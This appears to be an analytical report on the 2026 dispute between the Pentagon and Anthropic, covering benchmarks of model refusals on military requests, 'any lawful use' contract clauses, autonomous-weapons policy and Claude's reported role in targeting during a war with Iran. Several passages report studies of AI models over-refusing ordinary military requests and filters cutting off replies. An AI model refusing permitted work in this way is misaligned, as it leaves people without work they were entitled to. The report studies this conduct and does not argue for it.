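The grading makes those gaps less convincing. The three AI judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also being tested, while Google's model was not on the panel. Models may favour answers that resemble their own. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their judges for this bias and found an effect of no more than 0.03, which would be too small to explain all of Claude's lead in cities. But they used different judges and a different task.

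Li and colleagues also tested reliability by deleting 20% to 80% of the sentences in each scenario, or by replacing facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Performance fell sharply as they removed more information. Scenarios with missing or conflicting information resemble real intelligence work more closely than complete ones do, but a few weeks of ordinary use might not produce enough such cases to compare models.

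The leading models score almost equally on simple questions about military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics. AI models drafted the questions from official texts, and people checked them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1%. Most of the models were older or smaller, and their successors would have little room to improve. The researchers cautioned that a high score shows competence on structured questions and does not make a model ready for autonomous use.

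### How often models refuse military requests

Published refusal rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, mainly because researchers tested very different requests. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models and so benefits commercially if general-purpose models look unsuitable.

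US Army veterans wrote the study's 221 requests. The company told them to make the requests realistic and common, but also to choose ones that an AI model might treat as unsafe. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then decided whether the reply was a refusal, an evasive answer or an admission that the model lacked the information.

| Test | Material | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
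|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 requests likely to cause refusals | Claude Opus 4.5: 45.1% | GPT-5.2: 95.2% | Gemini 3 Flash: 54.6% | Grok 4: 45.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 136 conflict scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6: 8.1% | GPT-5.4 Pro: 18.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 10.3% | Not tested |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 multiple-choice questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 1.1% | GPT-5 Mini: 0% | Gemini 2.5: 0% | Not tested |
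| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Ten planning crises | Claude Fable 5.1: nine briefs cut off | None | None | None |

The two extremes differ because Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions to keep out violent content that might set off a safety filter, whereas FitzGerald and colleagues looked for requests that would. Neither rate measures how often a model would refuse in ordinary work. Even modest changes to the requests made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6% of the veterans' requests but 33% of 1,500 machine-written variations of them.

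A model's settings also affect how often it refuses. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83.3% of the veterans' requests when it reasoned before answering and 41.6% when it did not. A user who compares "Grok" with "ChatGPT" is therefore comparing particular configurations, and the result may change if an administrator changes a setting.

Refusals can also depend on the region involved. Li and colleagues found that the three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused a scenario from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. In a trial spread over five theatre commands, users working on the Middle East might get refusals that colleagues working on other regions do not, and an average for all 25 users would hide this difference.

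Some apparent refusals come from a separate filter around the model. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off nine planning briefs mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the ten crises. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues left those nine out, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 5. FitzGerald and colleagues also recorded blank replies from Anthropic's models and thought such filters would be fairly easy to remove for a military customer.

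The published rates probably overstate refusals inside the Pentagon, because the companies had loosened their safeguards for military customers. A version of ChatGPT that refused 95% of requests like the veterans' would be almost useless for those tasks, so any military users who like it are presumably using a more permissive version or asking for less sensitive things.

### Later claims about the replacements

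On 10 September, Michael gave reporters the first public comparison of the models in Maven. Vincent reported him as saying that users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". Michael added that each model had different attributes depending on the mission.

His account is very different from what staff and contractors said in March, when an IT contractor who worked with the Pentagon told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Officials across the federal government also widely considered Anthropic's models more capable than rival products.

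Both accounts could be accurate, because the models had changed in the six months between them. Michael was referring to newer versions of ChatGPT. The Pentagon had little reason to install newer versions of Claude while it was removing the product, so Maven users may have been comparing a recent OpenAI model with an older Anthropic one. The published tests are also consistent with a narrowing gap, since Claude was ahead early in the year and there was no clear leader by October. However, they used different tasks, so they cannot establish a trend.

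Michael, who had championed the change, did not say how many users he was describing or how he had learned their views. He did not present his remarks as the result of the 25-user trial, which took place outside Maven. His claim about Grok's speed is easier to test, since anyone with access could time the three models on the same requests. The results would not settle the contractor's complaint about consistency, and speed depends partly on the computers running the model and on how long the model reasons before it answers.

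Other officials at the same conference spoke to Vincent about GenAI.mil, which had added ChatGPT and Grok less than two weeks earlier. One used AI for everything possible and refused to look at staff work that had not gone through it at least once, but admitted that AI was "not perfect". The official who worked much faster at home with Claude warned the department not to "oversell" its progress.

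That official complained about the portal's missing features, not its models. According to Vincent, the portal's new ChatGPT service centred on chat, files, projects and customised assistants, with more features to follow. Someone who used Claude at home and ChatGPT at work might prefer Claude simply because it could do more on a home computer.

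## The demand for any lawful use

An "any lawful use" clause, which officials also call "all lawful uses," lets the Pentagon use an AI model for anything the law permits, even if the model's supplier objects. The clause removes only the supplier's rules, which are one of three kinds that can restrict how the military uses a model.

| Kind of limit | Who sets it | Who can change it | Effect of an "any lawful use" clause |
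|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress, the courts and treaties | Not the Pentagon | None |
| The department's own policy | Pentagon leaders | Pentagon leaders, unless a statute requires the rule | None, but the supplier has no say if the policy changes |
| A supplier's usage policy | The company, through a contract | Both parties, by renegotiating | The company can no longer forbid anything the law allows |

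In a hypothetical case, the law allows a commander to ask a model which of three enemy airfields to strike, Pentagon policy requires a second officer to review the answer, and the supplier forbids using its model to choose targets. An "any lawful use" clause would remove the supplier's ban. The second officer would still have to review the answer, but only as long as the Pentagon kept that policy.

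The clause also gives government lawyers the first decision on what counts as lawful, and a supplier that disagrees has no stricter contract term to invoke. Outsiders may never learn how the military used the model. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that "the whole game" was making sure systems were safe before deployment and checking afterwards how people had used them.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

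The Department of War (2026) made the clause standard in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum signed by Hegseth. It was one of three memoranda on AI and data from that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and said staff should remove obstacles in areas including testing, certification and contracting. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model may not behave as people intend.

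The clause appears near the end, in a passage where Hegseth also rejects models with ideological "tuning". He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth also made the department's own rules easier to change. He ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, was responsible for setting up the board. There is no public evidence that it waived a rule on weapons or surveillance, but its powers help explain why a supplier might not accept Pentagon policy as a substitute for a limit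 in its own contract.

### The negotiations and the ultimatum

The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for the clause since the previous autumn, so the memorandum extended an existing demand to the whole industry. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. A court filing later made the emails public. According to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), the talks stalled for several weeks, partly because Amodei was ill in December. Michael wrote on 14 January to restart them.

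Amodei replied the next day, explaining in detail the restrictions he wanted. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concluded that the two men were fighting over these guardrails rather than over access to Claude, which the military already had.

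Both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei each complained about the publicity. According to Axios, someone who was apparently an official acknowledged that the dispute helped the Pentagon set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

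Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", more than four months before his deadline for the rest of the industry.

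Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the two limits.

The threats were compatible as bargaining tactics, since either would have hurt Anthropic, but they are harder to reconcile as judgments about the company. An official could reasonably consider Claude essential and still think it risky to depend on Anthropic. But an official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage military software would have little reason to force it to supply more. The California court treated the threat to force supply as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

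Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, but accepted that the Pentagon had the right to choose suppliers that shared its vision. He also said the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

The talks continued after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the following day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael told Amodei by email that he and the department's lawyers had reviewed the latest draft, adding, "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, dated 3 March, designating it a supply-chain risk. Michael's email suggests he still thought a contract was possible, though he may have been exaggerating to get a quick signature.

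### The Pentagon's argument

Trump and Hegseth started from the principle that elected leaders and their appointees decide which lawful military actions to take. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Unlike the head of a company, a president who uses the military badly can be voted out.

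Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, as Amodei wrote in his refusal. A company that will not sell its product for one purpose leaves the government free to pursue that purpose in another way. The Pentagon's best answer is that in February it had no other way, at least on classified networks, where Claude was the only model in use. That was a real difficulty, but it would have eased as other models arrived.

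Officials also argued that a limit stricter than the law gives a company a say in operations. In a memorandum of 2 March justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, likewise objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

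Yet the Pentagon had worked under these limits for more than a year, and a company has little control over how its product is used if it cannot see that use. In February, Axios' anonymous sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough of the military's work to know whether staff were following its policy. Anthropic later gave the California court evidence that it could neither see directly how the Pentagon used Claude nor read staff's prompts. That evidence deserves more weight than the sources' remarks, because the government had strong reason to rebut it and did not.

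The Pentagon's concern about uncertainty still holds despite this objection. Someone has to decide what "mass surveillance" covers, and if the company and a military command disagree, even in good faith, officers may not know whether they can proceed. Better drafting could reduce this problem but not remove it. "Lawful" also needs interpreting, but the Pentagon's own lawyers would do that.

Third, officials told Axios that the military could not argue with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the fact. A commander facing a swarm of attack drones may have only seconds to respond, too little time to consult a supplier's lawyers.

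A ban on a whole category of use does not require such a consultation, because staff know in advance what they may not do. But if the ban covered the only weapon able to stop the swarm, the commander would have to break the contract or go without the weapon. Negotiators could deal with foreseeable emergencies by writing exceptions into the contract. Time pressure is therefore a strong argument against asking a company to approve individual uses, but a weaker one against fixed limits.

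### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued that a model's maker is well placed to know where the model fails. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable to kill without human involvement, and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended if it were used for surveillance.

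The Pentagon could reply that it knows more than Anthropic about weapons and battlefields and also tests models before using them. A company does not know that its model will fail at a use it has never tested. One of Axios' sources said AI companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, or why.

Anthropic treated that ignorance as a reason to refuse, since a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. But a lack of testing justifies a limit only until someone has done the tests. The argument also fits weapons better than surveillance, because a more accurate model would make autonomous weapons safer but mass surveillance more effective, which was the concern behind Anthropic's other objections.

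Both sides could agree on how often Claude failed and still disagree about whether to accept the risk, because testing can help estimate the risk but accepting it is a judgment about war and public safety. Axios' source asked whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour might be so catastrophic that nobody should take it. Hegseth had already said in January that the risk of delay outweighed the risk of imperfect models.

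Amodei defended the surveillance limit by telling Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that lawmakers had not written the current rules with it in mind. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in a March 2026 brief to the D.C. Circuit. The brief described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

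If the law is out of date, Congress can change it, and a critic may reasonably ask why a company's executives should fill the gap. Another company might fill it with values that Anthropic would dislike. But Anthropic's contract covered only its own product and did not stop Congress from legislating. Pentagon policy could also fill the gap in the meantime, but Hegseth had just told officials to revise that policy and given a board the power to waive it. These points show that a company may have reasons to want a written promise before Congress acts, but not that Anthropic drew the line in the right place.

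Finally, Anthropic said that a customer who disliked its terms could buy elsewhere. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, listed ordinary ways for the Pentagon to leave: ending a contract whenever that served the government's interest, negotiating the removal of a subcontractor, or declining to sign another agreement. Anthropic wrote that Hegseth had already cancelled its agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company did not ask the court to restore that agreement.

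The Pentagon could not stop using Claude quickly, and Trump's own order gave the department six months to phase it out. During that time, the freedom to buy elsewhere was worth less than Anthropic's argument implied. But Anthropic could fairly reply that Amodei had offered to help with the move and that the Pentagon had known about the limits when it built its systems around Claude. Hegseth also said in February that he had many other suppliers to choose from, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's terms left the military no choice.

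### The alleged telephone rule

Michael's most serious charge was that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He made it in the memorandum of 2 March without explaining it, then gave details on 24 March, after Anthropic had sued, in a declaration to the California court. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits.

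In its April brief, Anthropic denied ever saying that it wanted an approval role. The California court found no evidence that the company had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. The court described the telephone proposal that Michael recounted as an offer to allow exceptions.

These versions may describe the same conversation. The existing contract already prohibited the two uses, so Anthropic's negotiators would have seen an offer to lift a ban in an emergency as a concession. Michael would have seen the same offer as making the military ask a company for permission, because the Pentagon wanted a contract with no limits beyond the law.

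If Michael's account is accurate, the proposal was a bad one. An officer could not count on reaching the right executive during an attack, and the executive would have had little information and only minutes to decide. It would also have been the kind of ad hoc control that Amodei later said Anthropic had never attempted. However, the evidence is one official's recollection, written more than three months later for a lawsuit in which he was defending his own memorandum. The proposal also never became part of a contract, so it cannot show how the existing limits worked.

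### The question about Venezuela

The Pentagon's other complaint was about the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. It told Axios that an Anthropic executive had afterwards raised concerns about the use of Claude. Anthropic denied this account.

Michael described what appears to be the same episode in his court papers. He said an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation, in a comment to a Pentagon software supplier. Michael argued that the existing contract clearly permitted the use, and cited the comment as a sign of Anthropic's hostility.

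The California court noted that this established little, since the executive might have been asking whether Claude could do the job, whether the use was legal, or whether it was right. Michael did not claim that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and the government did not dispute that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

The D.C. Circuit gave the matter more weight. In September, its majority wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from "an ongoing overseas military operation" had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The court's April order, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, had also mentioned a recent disagreement about military uses that the Pentagon considered permissible.

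The accounts differ on when the question came up. According to Axios, the Pentagon said it came after the raid, while Michael wrote that it came "during a time of active military operations". If the executive spoke after the raid, the remark could not have affected it, though officers might still have worried about the next raid. An objection during the operation would have been more alarming. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, a commentary on the August ruling, CDR Salamander (2026) complained that first-hand accounts from either side were scarce. The exact words of this conversation are still not public.

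A supplier might ask such a question for ordinary reasons, such as finding out how its product performed. But the Pentagon had some reason to be uneasy, because the question came from its only supplier of a model for classified work, during a contract dispute. The episode therefore only weakly supports the concern about conflicting interpretations. Anthropic did not block the use, and when the Pentagon raised the matter with Amodei, he agreed that the use was acceptable.

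### Whether a limit known in advance is a veto

Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true objective was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. A veto normally means the power to block a particular decision at the time it is made, whereas a written limit applies to a category of cases and both parties know about it beforehand.

In another invented example, an airline charters planes to the Army but will not carry ammunition. The Army knows the rule and books another carrier for its shells, so the airline has no veto over where the Army fights. But if the airline had the only planes at a remote base, and its manager decided on the runway whether a crate of flares counted as ammunition, that decision could stop an operation, even though the written rule was the same.

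Anthropic's position in early 2026 had features of both cases. It had put its limits in writing, and the Pentagon had accepted them. But Claude was the only model on classified networks, and the two sides had not fully settled what the limits covered. If the Pentagon had agreed to the telephone rule, the company would have had something close to a veto over exceptions, though only for uses the contract already banned.

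Anthropic's limits were conditions on the sale of its product, and calling them a veto overstates its power. The Pentagon's dependence on that product made the conditions unusually powerful for a time. A second approved model would have removed most of that power without any change to Anthropic's contract. Hegseth pointed to this solution in his own January memorandum, where he ordered programme managers to design AI systems so that they could replace components quickly.

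The D.C. Circuit majority opened its September ruling with a narrower concern, that the Pentagon could not be certain Claude would work when needed. A planner would care about that even if Anthropic never meant to block anything. An "any lawful use" clause removes the contractual uncertainty, but a model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them.

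## Autonomous weapons and human judgment over force

Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was stricter than US policy, which permits autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's own reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that news reports often misstate this policy. An "any lawful use" clause could therefore allow the Pentagon to put a supplier's model into such a weapon. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have done so with Claude or any other leading model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

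In the war against Iran, the military used Claude in software that helped people find and choose targets. Anthropic's limit allowed that. The war raised the question of how meaningful a person's approval is when software proposes targets faster than anyone can check them.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012 and the current one on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update by early September, but no newer version appears to have been public by early December.

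Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone activates it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention". Selecting a target means identifying what to attack, and engaging it means using force. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, so a weapon with quite simple software can qualify. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. That arguably made it an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

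Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track them, suggest an order of priority or steer itself to the point of impact.

All these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". According to the Congressional Research Service, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. No one has to approve each shot. A commander might, for example, confirm that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, then release a drone there for an hour without ever seeing the ship it hits.

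A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. This makes some sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire before a person could approve each shot. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive made clear what level was appropriate or who would decide. It also pointed out that the 2023 text had dropped the word "shall", which indicates a legal obligation.

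Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Its controls must show what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and lawyers must review it.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military uses them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require new approval. Supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles do not need this review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive it for "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of waivers.

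The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level. Officials therefore still have to decide how many such attacks are acceptable.

### What Anthropic's limit covered

In his February statement for Anthropic, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he said current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but by its account the department did not accept.

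| Type of system | Who selects the target | Pentagon directive | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A person, with advice from software | Does not apply unless the software is part of a weapon system | Allowed |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A person | Applies, without the extra senior review | Apparently allowed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while a person can stop it | Applies, with senior review except for some defensive uses | Unclear |
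| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | Applies, with senior review for any lethal use | Forbidden |

The Pentagon's rules and Anthropic's don't clearly match when a person only supervises a weapon. Suppose Claude aimed and fired the guns defending a ship while a sailor watched, ready to press a stop button. The Pentagon would call that an autonomous weapon. Under the wording of Amodei's statement, Anthropic might have forbidden it because the software both selected and engaged the targets, or allowed it because the sailor was still in the loop.

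The limit does not seem to have blocked anything the Pentagon planned to do at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". His statement was not a binding promise, however, and the Pentagon's main objection was to a supplier setting such a limit at all.

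The boundary between decision support and weapons is also open to dispute. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so software that finds a target and recommends a missile can fall outside it, even though the missile is covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

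That change would suit the way AI is now used in war, where software can shape a decision long before anyone fires. But almost any military software, including maps, weather forecasts and email, contributes to some attack. A workable rule would have to separate programs that propose or rank targets from those that only carry information, but Claude could do both in the same conversation.

### Rapid approval and lost contact

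In a hypothetical case, a model ranks 40 possible targets and an officer approves each one after five seconds. Because the officer selects the targets, the weapons that strike them are not autonomous under the directive. The model's ranking would not cross Anthropic's limit either. The directive calls for controls that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but it sets no minimum time for each decision.

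How much an officer's approval protects people depends on how many bad proposals the officer catches. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong, officers who catch 90% of the errors let two through, while officers who catch 10% let 18 through, even though a human makes the final decision in both cases. To catch errors, an officer needs time, the freedom to refuse, and preferably information that did not come from the software, because someone who sees only the summary that produced a mistake is unlikely to notice it.

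Some drones can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and explode on impact.

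Under the Pentagon's definitions, a drone that finishes an attack on an aircraft its operator chose is semi-autonomous, much like a missile that guides itself after launch. If the drone loses contact, the operator can no longer call off the attack, but the drone is still semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target. If the aircraft is gone and the drone picks another that no operator has selected, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

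Groups of targets are harder to classify. The directive lets an operator choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks in the area, since some might never have belonged to the formation. If the drones attack unlawfully, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

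Outsiders may not be able to tell from the hardware how autonomous a weapon is. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to complete a mission while an operator supervises. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator still decided whether to attack. New instructions or software settings might be enough to change that. The manufacturer of Turkey's Kargu-2 drone says a person must control it during strikes. A United Nations report in 2021 described the drone's use without a data link against retreating forces in Libya, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this.

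### Claude in the Iran war

Claude provided decision support in Maven during the war, as far as anyone outside the government knows. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them, but did not separate Claude's contribution from that of the other tools. The Star noted in May that the full extent of Claude's use in targeting was not public.

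The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The targets included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. On the first day, US forces struck about 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds.

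These averages do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war. To judge the quality of human review, an investigator would need to know how long officers spent on each proposal, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected one. The Pentagon does not appear to have published that information.

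The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate military targets, while the New York Times and other news organisations documented damage to civilian facilities. Critics blamed excessive reliance on AI for mistaken strikes and unnecessary deaths. The damage alone cannot show whether AI caused the mistakes, since militaries also hit the wrong buildings without it.

### The Minab school strike

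On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles struck the compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 students were present. Most were girls aged seven to twelve.

Estimates of the death toll vary. Amnesty International counted more than 150 deaths, at least 120 of them children, according to The Next Web. Just Security reports that at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died, and the Arms Control Association reports more than 170 deaths, mostly of students. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives the highest figure, at least 175. All four sources report that most or many of the dead were children.

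The school stood beside, or within, a larger compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a preliminary US military finding, reported by the New York Times and relayed by Futurism, officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found newer information in satellite images, which showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017 and new walls around a neighbouring clinic in 2022.

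Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise relied on unnamed sources. It noted that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared recent satellite photographs with earlier ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a review.

AI's role in the strike, if any, is unknown. The Asser Institute's legal commentary *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that planners may not have used Maven's Claude-powered functions for the attack. Investigators were still checking whether AI models or other data-processing programs had contributed. Officials told the newspaper that the bombing was human error regardless of what the investigators found.

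"Human error" does not rule out the possibility that AI contributed. A language model might have repeated the old description of the site in a summary, or ranking software might have moved the site up a list. The pace of the first day's attacks might have left officers no time to look at new photographs. Old data could produce the same mistake in any of these cases, or with no AI involved. Determining which happened would require the records of how planners found the target and who checked it.

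The Pentagon had not released such an account by the summer. Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March, but also alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. The New York Times later reported, citing US officials, that the continuing investigation had found the United States responsible. About four months after the strike, Amnesty International USA complained that the Pentagon was still not answering questions. By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the investigation.

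In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He said such a use would still not have broken Anthropic's limits, because "a human makes the final decision", and he thought this principle "was obeyed here".

The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether anyone had obeyed the principle if he did not know how the military had used Claude. That is a fair criticism of his last remark, though the reports that officers created the coordinates give the remark some support. His main claim does not depend on those facts. The limit concerned weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so software that helped an officer choose the wrong building would not have crossed it.

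Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is much narrower than a promise to keep Claude away from deadly mistakes. Anthropic can oppose autonomous weapons and support military planning without contradicting itself. But the limit did not address whether the officer had the time and information to reject a bad target, which would also matter to anyone who wanted it to protect civilians.

### Whether current models are too unreliable

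Amodei had no test results from weapons to support his judgment about reliability, since Anthropic had never tested Claude for that use. The strongest evidence for his view comes from written tasks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted harmful mistakes in planning briefs, and Li and colleagues found that performance dropped when facts were missing or in conflict.

These are troubling results for a system that would act without a person checking it. However, a drone's targeting software may have to recognise a radar signal or follow a vehicle in a video, and a small specialised program might do either better than Claude. The targeting software might never have to write a planning brief. The Harpy dealt with a narrow class of targets that it could detect by their transmissions, but picking out a soldier who is trying to surrender is far harder.

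Tests of an actual weapon would have to measure how often it attacked the wrong target. Confirming a rate below one mistake in 10,000 attacks would take about 30,000 test attacks without a mistake. Testers could simulate most of these attacks, but then the result would depend on how well the simulation matched the battlefield. An enemy who learned how the weapon recognised targets could also use decoys, so a good test result might no longer hold a month later.

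Frequent model updates complicate the approval of autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, but the directive can require a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially. An autonomous weapon that uses a language model might therefore need repeated approvals, or else run an older version than staff use at their desks. Because models change so often, Amodei's judgment in February 2026 does not establish whether later ones are reliable enough.

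Judging whether an autonomous weapon is "reliable enough" also requires comparing it with people, who misidentify targets too, especially when they are tired or frightened. A fair test would give a human crew and an autonomous system the same sensor data, time limits and jamming, then count both wrongful attacks and missed threats. It should also include people working with the software's advice, because they might correct its mistakes or trust it too much and do worse than they would alone.

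Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who created Project Maven, warned at a Stanford University workshop in early June that adding Claude to Maven could have "unexpected impacts" and weaken human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. His warning carries some weight because he had strong reasons to want Maven to succeed, but it is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement of officers' behaviour.

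### The case for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, which the Congressional Research Service gives as their expected advantage. If a military insisted on approving every target, it could not use its drones to attack where jamming was heaviest, because it would lose contact with them mid-attack. The need for speed is a similar argument for using autonomous weapons to defend against many missiles at once, and the Pentagon's directive already makes those weapons easier to approve.

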